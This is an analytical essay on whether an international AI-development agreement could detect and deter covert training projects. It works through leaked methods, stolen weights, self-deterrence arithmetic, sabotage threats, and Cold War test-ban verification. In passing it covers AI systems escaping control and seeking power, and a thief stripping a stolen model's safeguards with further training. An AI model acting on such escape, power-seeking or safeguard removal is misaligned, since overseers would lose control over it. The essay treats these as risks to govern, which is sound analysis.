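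Kokotajlo said in the same discussion that a covert project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, where the legal projects keep growing, but might gain one if the world had shut down all AI development. By 2040 such a project might have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and be within a few years of automating AI research. His assessment again compares the project with its rivals, but for the risk of an accident, a hundredfold efficiency gain makes 100,000 chips equivalent to ten million whether or not anyone else is still training models.

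### How leaks would undo the margin

A hidden project could use methods discovered elsewhere. If a legal company finds a way to train models with a third of the computing, one employee may be enough to leak the method. Plan A would make such methods even easier to obtain. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, it would require publishing the model designs and training methods used in frontier training centres, so that outsiders could spot dangerous practices and check compliance.

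The plan accepts this drawback because algorithms spread to covert projects anyway and chips do not. It therefore lets the legal companies advance mainly by using more chips, while regulators hold back improvements in method. Compulsory publication was also meant to discourage companies from investing in new methods, since competitors could copy them at once, but one author later conceded that most of the restraint has to come from regulation. If regulation fails, a covert project can use the whole world's research and will get the efficiency gains shown in the table.

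A covert project could also use a legal model by training a cheaper system on the stronger model's answers, as Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of doing with Claude. A pause would make this less helpful over time, because the strongest available model would stop improving.

Stealing a finished model would save a cheater nearly all the computing used to train it. A model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, may take up terabytes, but *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, published by AI Frontiers, notes that copying them is trivial for someone with unrestricted access. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would fit on about 25 of them. A thief could run the model in a single room, far too small a site for satellites to recognise, and could remove its safeguards with a little more training.

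Theft matters most if the agreement permits models that are safe only while they are guarded. Under a hardwired pause at today's frontier, a thief would get roughly what the public can already use. Plan A would eventually allow systems as able as the best human experts, and it relies on physical security to keep them inside the data centres. It would make their outside connections so slow that sending the weights out would take decades, and it would have staff searched for storage devices. One insider who smuggled the weights past those searches would give a covert project in a day the capability that its own chips might have taken ten years to produce.

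## Whether fear of disaster or sabotage would stop cheating

Premise 4 fails if every government that could hide a dangerous AI project would be too afraid to run one, either because it might lose control of the system or because a rival might find and sabotage the project.

### Why frightened states might comply

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against the United States racing China to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly every mental task. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build such a system could defeat any other, even one with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept that assumption but see it as a reason not to race, because a system able to beat every army in the world could also beat its owner's army if it escaped control. The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, since rivals would otherwise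 keep pace or intervene, and a sudden jump would leave engineers little time to develop ways of controlling the system.

They therefore expect well-informed leaders to prefer that nobody builds it. In their illustrative scores, each of two states gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state then does best by doing the same as the other, a situation they call a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating regardless of what the other does.

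These scores imply that an agreement needs little trust. If a state thinks its rival is complying with probability q, holding back gives it an average score of 10q, while racing gives it 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore believe that verification "could be far from perfect" and still allow cooperation. They even suggest that the prospect of war with an alarmed rival may be enough to enforce a treaty.

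The confidence a state needs in its rival is this low because racing alone scores only 2. If racing alone scored 9, a state would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival was complying to comply itself, and if it scored 11, the state would race even when certain of its rival's compliance. A leader who trusts his engineers to control the system would score racing alone much higher than 2, so giving it a 2 already assumes the fear that produces compliance.

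The reasoning is also strongest for superintelligence, because a government might hide a project that went only somewhat beyond the agreed limit, expecting a useful lead and much less danger. Katzke and Futerman add that even a controlled superintelligence could let the few people in charge of it overthrow their own government, which should worry a democracy but might appeal to a dictator.

They also describe how a frightened state might build the system anyway. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if it stops, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control itself, so it goes ahead. If inspections lowered its estimate for China to 5 per cent, it would stop. Verification can therefore prevent cheating by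 reassuring honest states as well as by catching violators.

### The argument among readers of Plan A

In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of Plan A, one participant thought that neither the United States nor China would want a covert project, because governments willing to accept such a drastic deal would be "genuinely afraid of AI". Another disagreed, arguing from game theory that each country can gain power over the other by building an AI more capable than would be best for the two together. If both are very afraid, this participant said, they will agree on a lower limit and then exceed it.

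A small example shows how far the reply holds. Suppose each step in capability beyond the limit is worth 4 to a cheater, and the added risk of an accident subtracts 1 from the value of the first step, 2 from the second, 3 from the third and so on. The cheater takes three steps and stops, because the fourth would bring no net gain. If greater fear doubles the amounts subtracted, the cheater stops after one step. Lowering the legal limit does not change where the cheater stops, only how much of its work is illegal.

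Fear therefore makes a cheater stop sooner without making it comply. It would comply only if the limit were at or above the point where fear would stop it anyway, and an agreement is meant to hold both countries below that point. This argument is weaker if the danger rises sharply just above the limit, because the first step past the limit then adds the most risk. But nobody knows where the danger rises sharply, and the government that cheats may be the one that thinks it is still far from that level.

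Another participant in the discussion observed that countries sometimes keep their commitments out of honour, even when they would gain by cheating. That is true, but honour is a different reason from fear, and it would not reassure a rival that doubted it. Plan A's designers rely on neither honour nor fear. According to Astral Codex Ten, they wanted a "trustless" agreement that would benefit each side even if the other was trying as hard as it could to cheat. Such an agreement works only as far as inspectors can find the chips.

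Another participant asked what would happen once both governments knew a method efficient enough for either to run a superintelligence without the other noticing. Each would have to refuse to use it, knowing that the other might use it secretly. The participant thought this was possible but "a significantly higher bar" than being worried enough to support a deal. If training keeps getting cheaper, an agreement made while projects are easy to see may eventually depend on both governments refusing in this way.

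### When cheating pays

Fear, detection and punishment can all go into one rough calculation. A government cheats if

(1 − p)G > pL + dS

Here p is the government's own estimate of its chance of losing control, G is what it gains if it keeps control, and L is what it loses if it does not. d is the chance that others detect the project, and S is what the government loses from the sanctions that would follow.

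Suppose the gain G is 10, the loss L is 100 and there is no chance of detection. Cheating is worthwhile if 10 − 10p is greater than 100p, so the risk p must be below 10/110, or about 9 per cent. A government that estimates its risk at 20 per cent expects an average gain of 8 and an average loss of 20, so it does not cheat.

Suppose the true risk of disaster is 20 per cent and ten governments could each start a project. Nine estimate the risk at about 22 per cent and the tenth at 5 per cent. Their estimates are right on average, but the tenth government expects to gain 9.5 and lose 5, so it cheats, even though its project has a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

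Sanctions could deter the government. With a 50 per cent chance of detection and a sanction of 9, it expects to lose another 4.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of cheating. A small change in the estimated risk can alter the decision, however, and a government that put the risk at 4 per cent would still cheat. The table gives the sanction at which different governments would be indifferent between cheating and complying.

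| Government's estimate of losing control | Expected benefit of cheating, before sanctions | Sanction needed if detection is 50% likely | Sanction needed if detection is 10% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 2% | 7.8 | 15.6 | 78 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 9 | 45 |
| 8% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 20% | −12 | none | none |

The less a government fears an accident, the harsher the sanction needed to stop it from cheating. If detection is only 10 per cent likely, a government with no fear of an accident would be deterred only by a punishment as bad as the accident.

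A sanction can affect only the decision to cheat. Once the engineers have started work, cutting off their country's trade does not make the system easier to control, and it may make them hurry. If inspectors instead stop half of all such projects in time, the chance of disaster from each falls from 20 per cent to 10. The prospect of being stopped also deters better than a sanction alone, because the cheater would lose its gains too. For the government that puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, a sanction of 4.5 would then be enough instead of 9.

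Governments with accurate estimates may cheat too, because they count only their own losses. If an accident would cost each of ten countries 100, the total loss is 1,000, and the gamble is worthwhile for the ten together only if the chance of an accident is below about 1 per cent. Between 1 and 9 per cent, a well-informed but selfish government would go ahead even though the ten countries together could expect to lose.

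The calculation also assumes that a government loses nothing by staying out. Suppose it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival's covert project will leave it 100 worse off, and that building first would prevent this. It then loses 20 on average by staying out, and does better by cheating if p is below about 27 per cent. Even the nine cautious governments, which estimate p at 22 per cent, would then start their own projects.

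These values are invented, and a leader who equated losing control with the end of his country might put L far above 100. If L were 10,000, even the government that estimated the risk at 5 per cent would stay out. Self-deterrence could work very well on leaders who believe in the danger and regard it as total. It does little to restrain a leader who thinks the risk is zero, because the expected loss is then zero however large L is.

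### The most optimistic government decides

In the example with ten governments, the one that most underestimates the danger cheats. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general pattern, in which the most optimistic of several parties decides for all of them when each can act alone. In one of the paper's examples, twenty technologically advanced nations each consider cooling the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and releases the particles, which cools the planet by almost a degree.

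Their model gives the action a true value V, and each party sees V plus a random error of its own. Suppose that V is negative, so nobody should act. If F(−V) is the chance that one party's error is too small to make the action look worthwhile, the chance that at least one of N parties acts by mistake is

1 − F(−V)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and set the action's true value, V, at −1. A single party then acts by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one party does so is about 50 per cent with four parties and 82 per cent with ten. If each of ten governments had an independent 5 per cent chance of underestimating the AI risk badly enough to cheat, the chance that at least one would cheat would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. With two governments it would be just under 10 per cent.

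These figures assume that the parties' errors are independent. Governments read much of the same research and may hire from the same companies, so their errors are probably correlated. That makes it less likely that only one party is too optimistic, but more likely that all of them are.

Everyone in the model wants the common good and is right on average. Bostrom and colleagues therefore suggest that each party ask what it should believe if it turned out to be the only one willing to act. In one version of the model, two parties should each act only if the action's value looks higher than 0.54, and four only if it looks higher than 1. Sharing evidence would also help, but a government planning a covert project cannot ask others why they disagree. It knows that they signed the agreement, which ought to make it hesitate unless it suspects them of cheating.

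Such a suspicion can overcome fear, as it did for the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. He vowed to tell nobody, because he thought the discovery threatened mankind. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project, according to Bostrom and colleagues. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

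### Threatening to wreck the project

If a government is too confident to fear disaster, rivals could try to make it fear sabotage instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They deny advocating attacks on other countries' data centres, and present MAIM as a standoff that may soon exist whether or not anyone plans it.

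A state whose spies discovered a rival's bid for AI dominance could quietly sabotage it, for example by having hackers or insiders spoil the training. If that failed, the state could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort it could bomb the site. Since each side would expect the other to do this, neither should think the bid worth making.

Nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, but sabotage would come before the AI system was finished. This is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can claim that MAIM also covers loss of control. A state that kept control of a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, the system itself would threaten them. The rivals would have a reason to stop the project in either case, so they would not need to predict which would happen. In that respect MAIM answers premise 2, because a rival's response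 can prevent an accident if it arrives early enough.

The three do not rely on self-deterrence. They expect that states in a close race may accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control. This is consistent with the calculation above for a government that suspects its rival.

### Nobody can sabotage what they cannot see

A state has to find a covert project before it can attack it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that even known projects would be hard to judge. Chips, data centres and computing power are fairly visible, but better algorithms, model designs and training data are harder to see and can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less money and equipment than comparable American models, surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations when it was released in January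 2025.

A false alarm or a missed advance would both be dangerous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and sabotage it, and China might hit back. Or American spies might miss a new model design, leaving the United States to respond too late. Progress could also come too suddenly to leave time to check. Each side might then expect the other to attack as soon as it suspected a breakthrough, and so attack first.

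Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have three answers to the problem of visibility. They expect spying to be fairly easy, and they think states could demand inspections under threat of sabotage and AI systems might eventually do some of the checking. These answers suit a large company better than a hidden laboratory. Spies can probably get into a company with thousands of employees, but a covert project would employ far fewer people and choose them for their discretion. A government can demand to inspect a site only if it has some idea where the site is. AI verifiers might help with smaller projects, but AI Frontiers objects that a deterrent should not depend on tools that do not yet exist.

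*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage can work only within a narrow range of security. AI projects must be secure enough to keep their systems from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival governments to see their progress and damage them. A covert project would try to fall outside that range. Weak security at the legal companies could even help it steal a finished model.

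*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who has not heard of it. The paper also argues that any such arrangement would probably be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a project needs. It adds that MAIM could make AI itself more dangerous. To stay competitive, each state would want systems that strongly favoured its own side and policed its rivals, which might encourage the systems to seek power.

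How much sabotage adds to deterrence depends mainly on the chance of finding the project. The participant who expected frightened governments to comply also thought it over 70 per cent likely that spies would discover a covert project, and that bombing would very probably follow. If detection always ends the project, an extra penalty of about 2 is enough to stop the government that estimates its risk at 5 per cent from cheating when the chance of detection is 70 per cent, but the penalty would have to be about 40 if that chance were 10 per cent. The participant's estimate assumed a world that had dismantled its chip industry and a project with some 100,000 hidden chips, so it is weak evidence about smaller projects.

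### Knowing how far a rival has got

Better spying might also have a drawback. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity measures how much each team would hate to see another succeed. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

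The paper compares three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. When capabilities are public, the leader can see when its rival is close, and it then cuts its precautions.

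In the model, disaster is always least likely when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but learning more does not always raise the risk further. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 67 per cent if all capabilities are public. When capability counts for little, a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, while a team that can see it is well ahead does not need to.

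This effect is a concern for MAIM, which requires rivals to watch each other's progress closely. If the threat of sabotage failed to stop the race, the spying could make the leaders more reckless. But the teams in the model can't sabotage each other or agree not to race. Under a treaty, information could have the opposite effect, because a government has less reason to hurry if an inspector reports that its rival has no forbidden project. Armstrong and colleagues also find that lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

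### Carrying out the threat

The threat of sabotage will deter a government only if it believes its rival would carry it out. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines Plan A's version of MAIM, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from China. China's data centres would be in Canada, on the same terms. If either country broke the agreement, the other would cut off the messages and destroy the violator's data centres.

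Forethought, a research group, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons counts against Plan A. The United States does not attack Russia because Russia would strike back. By the same reasoning, China would not destroy America's data centres because America would then destroy China's. The threat of retaliation protects whichever side has not attacked, which in Plan A would be the cheater. The enforcer would also have to destroy the cheater's chip factories and robots to stop it from rebuilding, and could expect to lose its own, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

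China would therefore have to accept enormous and certain losses to stop a danger that some of its leaders might doubt. A few days of hesitation could be too long. Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for a human decision. That would make the threat more believable, but it would leave nobody to question a false alarm, as Petrov did in 1983.

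A small covert site would be easier to destroy than a country's whole AI industry, so a threat to destroy it would be more believable if anyone found the site. But bombing a building in a nuclear power could start a war, and the evidence about a single small building would often be ambiguous. A government would take that risk only if it was still very afraid of what was inside. Forethought notes that presidents change and that public support for restraint may fade. If leaders in both countries came to believe that AI was easy to control, one of them might start a covert project, and the other might decide that stopping it was not worth a war.

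## Whether one missed violation makes an agreement unacceptable

Fear and the threat of sabotage might stop most governments from starting a covert project, but probably not all, and inspectors could miss some of the projects that went ahead. The argument is therefore that an AI agreement cannot tolerate even small undetected violations. Few people would object if this means only that states should try very hard to prevent violations, but if it means that states should refuse any agreement that might miss one, it rules out every agreement, because inspectors can always miss something.

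### The strict view

Eliezer Yudkowsky put the strict view bluntly in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023. He wanted governments to shut down all the large computer clusters that train AI, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and keep lowering that limit as algorithms became more efficient, with no exemptions for governments or armed forces. He argued that "we all live or die as one", whichever country builds the system.

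He therefore argued that if spies reported that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, other countries should be ready to destroy the cluster by airstrike. They should fear a war less than a breach of the ban. In the same article, he wanted nuclear-armed allies to be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has since published a draft agreement that is milder in tone. Scher and colleagues would answer a violation with diplomacy and sanctions before trying to disrupt the project. But they start from the same belief, that anyone who builds superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone. They call a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds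 of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. They also argue that inspectors can't ignore a hidden stock of chips once the legal stock has grown much larger, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical AI disaster more than the nuclear war his measures might cause. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the article, a reader complained that Yudkowsky was proposing to attack countries whether or not they had signed anything.

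States could live with small nuclear violations partly because nobody had to go to war over them. But under Yudkowsky's proposal, enforcing the agreement could itself start a nuclear war.

As a rough calculation, if a suspicion about a site has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and a real project there would have a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, destroying the site removes a 5 per cent risk. If a nuclear war would be as bad as the AI catastrophe, the strike reduces the total risk only if its chance of starting one is below 5 per cent. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times worse than nuclear war would accept a chance of up to 50 per cent. One reader of Yudkowsky's TIME article commented on LessWrong that nearly everybody would call his proposals deranged if the risk from AI were about 1 per cent, and would support them if it were 50 per cent or more.

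The strict view is also less absolute than it sounds, since Yudkowsky himself accepts one risk to reduce another. Scher and colleagues considered eliminating existing AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a more permissive agreement that keeps the chips in use, to balance safety with what governments might accept. Their draft lets people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. They concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

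### Compared with no agreement

Comparing an agreement with having none has a long history in arms control. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe how Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, saw some risk in the American position on inspecting for secret nuclear tests but supported a treaty because he thought the risk would be greater without one. Plan A takes the same approach. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay that criticises the plan, Plan A asks readers to compare it with real alternatives and not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody has to make hard choices.

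Suppose that, with no agreement, six open projects each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47 per cent. Now suppose that an agreement stops all six but leaves a 20 per cent chance that inspectors miss one covert project, and that secrecy makes this project three times as dangerous, with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk under the agreement is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. That is still a terrible risk, but it is about an eighth of the risk without the agreement.

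Even if inspectors were certain to miss the covert project, the agreement would reduce the risk from 47 per cent to 30. The benefit would be smaller if the six open projects were not independent, since companies that use similar methods may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the risk without an agreement would be only 10 per cent, and the agreement would cut it to 6.

The table repeats the calculation for three levels of risk per open project, then adds a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war because enforcement might start one.

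| Chance of catastrophe from each open project | No agreement, six projects | Agreement that may miss one project | The same agreement with a 2% risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 6% | 8% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 2.1% |

If each open project has a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the danger of war hardly affects the comparison, but if the chance is 0.2 per cent, the agreement is more dangerous than having none. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore reason correctly and still reach opposite conclusions about the same agreement. The table also leaves out the downsides of an agreement that works, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge would include lost benefits from AI and losses for industry.

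The comparison also assumes that the agreement prevents the six projects rather than postponing them. If it lapses and all six go ahead with a 10 per cent risk each, the total risk is 1 − 0.94 × 0.9^6, or 50 per cent, which is slightly worse than having no agreement. If researchers use the delay to reduce each project's risk to 2 per cent, the total is about 17 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what people learn while the agreement lasts. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only under demanding conditions, which might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

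### Twenty years of small risks

The 6 per cent in the example covers the whole life of the agreement. If the risk recurs every year, an agreement that looks good for its first five years can look poor over a generation. At 2 per cent a year, the total chance of catastrophe is just under 10 per cent after five years and about 33 per cent after 20 (1 − 0.98^20). After 31 years it reaches 47 per cent, the same as in the open race.

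Whether the yearly risk rises or falls therefore matters more than where it starts. If it started at 2 per cent and fell by a fifth each year, the total risk would stay just under 10 per cent however long the agreement lasted. If it instead rose by a tenth each year, the total risk after 20 years would be about 70 per cent.

The risk from a missed violation would probably rise as training became more efficient, unless governments acted to limit it. Scher and colleagues note that progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, roughly two years of ordinary progress at once. Steady progress would give governments time to tighten the rules, but a jump could make a hidden stock of chips dangerous very quickly.

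The risk could instead fall as inspectors gain experience, hidden chips wear out and defences improve. Limits on AI research could also lower it by slowing the efficiency gains, which is why Scher and colleagues want them even though they think restricting research is normally a bad idea. If the risk doesn't fall, each extra year of the agreement is worth having only if it makes whatever follows safer by more than that year's 2 per cent risk.

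### Three inspections or seven

Supporters of strict verification can reply that states could negotiate a better agreement instead of choosing between a leaky one and none, but a better agreement may be harder to reach. Suppose that states have a 90 per cent chance of signing the agreement with the 6 per cent risk. A stricter version would halve that risk to 3 per cent, but its inspections are so intrusive that the chance of signature falls to 50 per cent. Counting the 47 per cent risk if the talks fail, the overall risk is about 10 per cent when seeking the looser agreement and 25 per cent when seeking the stricter one. The stricter version would need about an 84 per cent chance of signature to be the better choice, and even an agreement with perfect inspections would need about 78 per cent.

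The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But seismographs could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors.

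The United States at first asked for 20 inspections a year. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), the American negotiator Arthur Dean explained to his superiors that the United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. That meant 12 inspections if Soviet scientists were right that there were no more than 60 such events a year, and 20 if there were 100. Better instruments allowed Dean to lower the figure to between eight and ten. By February 1963 the American demand was down to seven, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, while the Soviet Union would accept only two or three.

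Dean told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that three inspections would in practice amount to one. He said the United States would never dare to use its last, and if it used the first, officials would argue over whether they could spare another. Kuznetsov later claimed that Dean himself had offered three, which Dean denied.

The two sides were arguing over whether to allow three inspections or seven. If 60 tremors were unexplained, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors picked sites at random, three inspections would have a 5 per cent chance of reaching the test and seven would have about 12 per cent. If ten of the 60 were tests, the chance of reaching at least one would be 43 per cent with three inspections and 74 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. Seven inspections were clearly better for catching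 a series of tests, but neither number came close to guaranteeing that inspectors would catch a lone test.

Mark Daley, a Canadian professor of computer science and his university's chief AI officer, draws lessons for AI from the episode in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He writes that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The American debate supports his view. President Eisenhower's Secretary of State, Christian Herter, would have accepted an "imperfect" system because he thought it would discourage cheating well enough. Conservative Republican senators wanted an ironclad one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried about verification too, but they also wanted to keep testing to stay ahead. According to ADST (2016), which collects American diplomats' recollections, the Western powers also feared that a treaty without rigorous controls would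 set a bad precedent.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. It ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, whose fallout may have killed more than 11,000 Americans, according to a government study's tentative estimate. But Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty also made underground tests routine, which helped both superpowers develop new weapons. A complete ban with three inspections a year might have been better, even if a few small tests had escaped notice. However, Daley notes that the two sides disagreed about procedures and treaty language as well as inspections, and the Joint Chiefs could probably have blocked a complete ban in the Senate.

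### Adequacy as a political choice

Political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that governments agreed on verification when the most important players wanted a treaty and thought that workable checks would not cost too much. Opponents of arms control used the difficulties of verification to block or weaken agreements. In *Verification and advanced co-operative security*, Gallagher (2002) observes that a state may demand exacting inspections because it wants high confidence in the other side or because it wants the talks to fail; the demand looks the same in both cases.

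Daley illustrates this with a real method of hiding nuclear tests, which was to explode the bomb inside a large underground cavity that would muffle the tremor. How practical this was depended on uncertain facts about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban assumed it would be easy and insisted that any remaining possibility of hiding a test ruled out a treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a country would suffer if caught. Daley expects similar disputes over how large a hidden AI training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability.

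Gallagher does not think that lax standards always suffice. In her 2002 essay, she also attributes Cold War tolerance of low-level cheating to the large forces each side kept, but she argues that no amount of military strength can make up for careless safety practices in work with dangerous germs. Premises 1 and 2 draw the same contrast between missiles and AI. This contrast supports a stricter standard for AI than for missiles, but not a demand for certainty.

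### What inspectors would also see

More inspection can give a state a reason to refuse an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) analysed a bargain between one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so many other secrets that the monitoring state would gain more by exploiting them in a war or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. If even the least intrusive inspections that would deter cheating reveal too much, the two states cannot make a deal.

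Suppose a state will comply only if inspectors have at least a 60 per cent chance of finding a violation, and its generals will refuse any inspections that raise the chance above 70 per cent, because of what else the inspectors would see. An agreement is then possible between 60 and 70 per cent. If legislators in the other country insist on 90 per cent, there will be no agreement, although both governments would have gained from one.

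Coe and Vaynman found this conflict behind the failure of arms control in several periods, including the Cold War. Iraq is their clearest example. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Inspectors who searched his palaces and questioned his security service might have helped his enemies kill him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and that mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

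The INF Treaty shows that states can sometimes resolve the conflict between inspection and secrecy. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept similar Soviet inspections of their own factories. They instead chose closer monitoring of a single production site, including a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing details of the permitted ones. They knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

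Coe and Vaynman expect a ban to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons, since one hidden weapon matters more when there should be none. An agreement that forbids dangerous AI systems resembles the ban. Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspections revealed no other secrets, a deal would always be possible and monitoring would never need to be perfect, because a state that complies saves the cost of arming and would lose that saving if caught cheating. But this result assumes that states judge their own interests correctly. An AI agreement would also have to catch governments that cheat because they underestimate the danger, so it would need more inspection than deterrence alone requires, and the range in which a deal is possible would be narrower.

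New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* recalls a struggle in the US State Department in 2003 and 2004 over talks with North Korea. The verification bureau wanted inspections that could find a hidden uranium programme, while the East Asia bureau feared that such strong demands would prevent any agreement.

Daley's main argument is that these difficulties make each other worse. His example is an American-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance and open them to monitoring. Each government would fear that inspectors' data on chip use might reveal how quickly it could mobilise its computers or which sites do military work, so it would restrict access. This would leave doubts about compliance, which opponents at home would use to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof would require more access and so increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools might not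 help, because a program that can find a forbidden training run in the data can also find other secrets. A government would also have to consider what a rival might learn years later from the data it had stored.

Daley supports his argument with reasoning rather than measurements, and the INF sensor suggests that clever design can sometimes get around the problem he describes. He wants a similar system for AI that would report whether a state is complying and let that state check what else the inspectors have learned. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. The agreement in his example is already demanding because it forbids any large run that a state has not declared and opened to monitoring, but it lets both countries go on developing more capable systems. A ban on dangerous systems would probably need still more access, and any remaining doubts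 about compliance would be more alarming. However, governments that really feared an uncontrolled system might reveal secrets to prevent one that they would never reveal just to get a little more warning.

### False accusations

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring can miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Real inspectors make both mistakes, and with any given set of instruments, reducing one increases the other. Suppose that 10,000 buildings in a country are large enough to hide a data centre and that ten of them do. An analyst who flags only buildings with strong signs finds six of the ten and wrongly flags about ten others, or one in a thousand. If the analyst accepts weaker signs, the search finds nine of the ten but wrongly flags about 100 others, or one in a hundred.

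On the strict view the longer list is better, because one missed project could be worse than a hundred mistaken suspicions. But its value depends on how governments use it. A leader who dismissed every warning on it would be right about 92 per cent of the time but would ignore nine real projects, while one who bombed every site would attack 100 innocent ones. By the earlier calculation, with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from a real project, bombing a site lowers the total risk only if the chance of nuclear war is below about 4 per cent for a site on the short list, or below 1 per cent for one on the longer list. This is one practical reason for the warning in Krass's 1985 book for SIPRI against trying to catch every violation.

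Ambiguous evidence makes these decisions harder. In an exchange with a Plan A author from the AI Futures Project, a critic of the plan noted that radar stations can detect a missile launch and that both sides know it. He wrote that an AI warning would be more like a verdict from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* similarly observes that somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count is an accounting error or the first sign of a covert project, and that leaders under pressure may explain away a real alarm.

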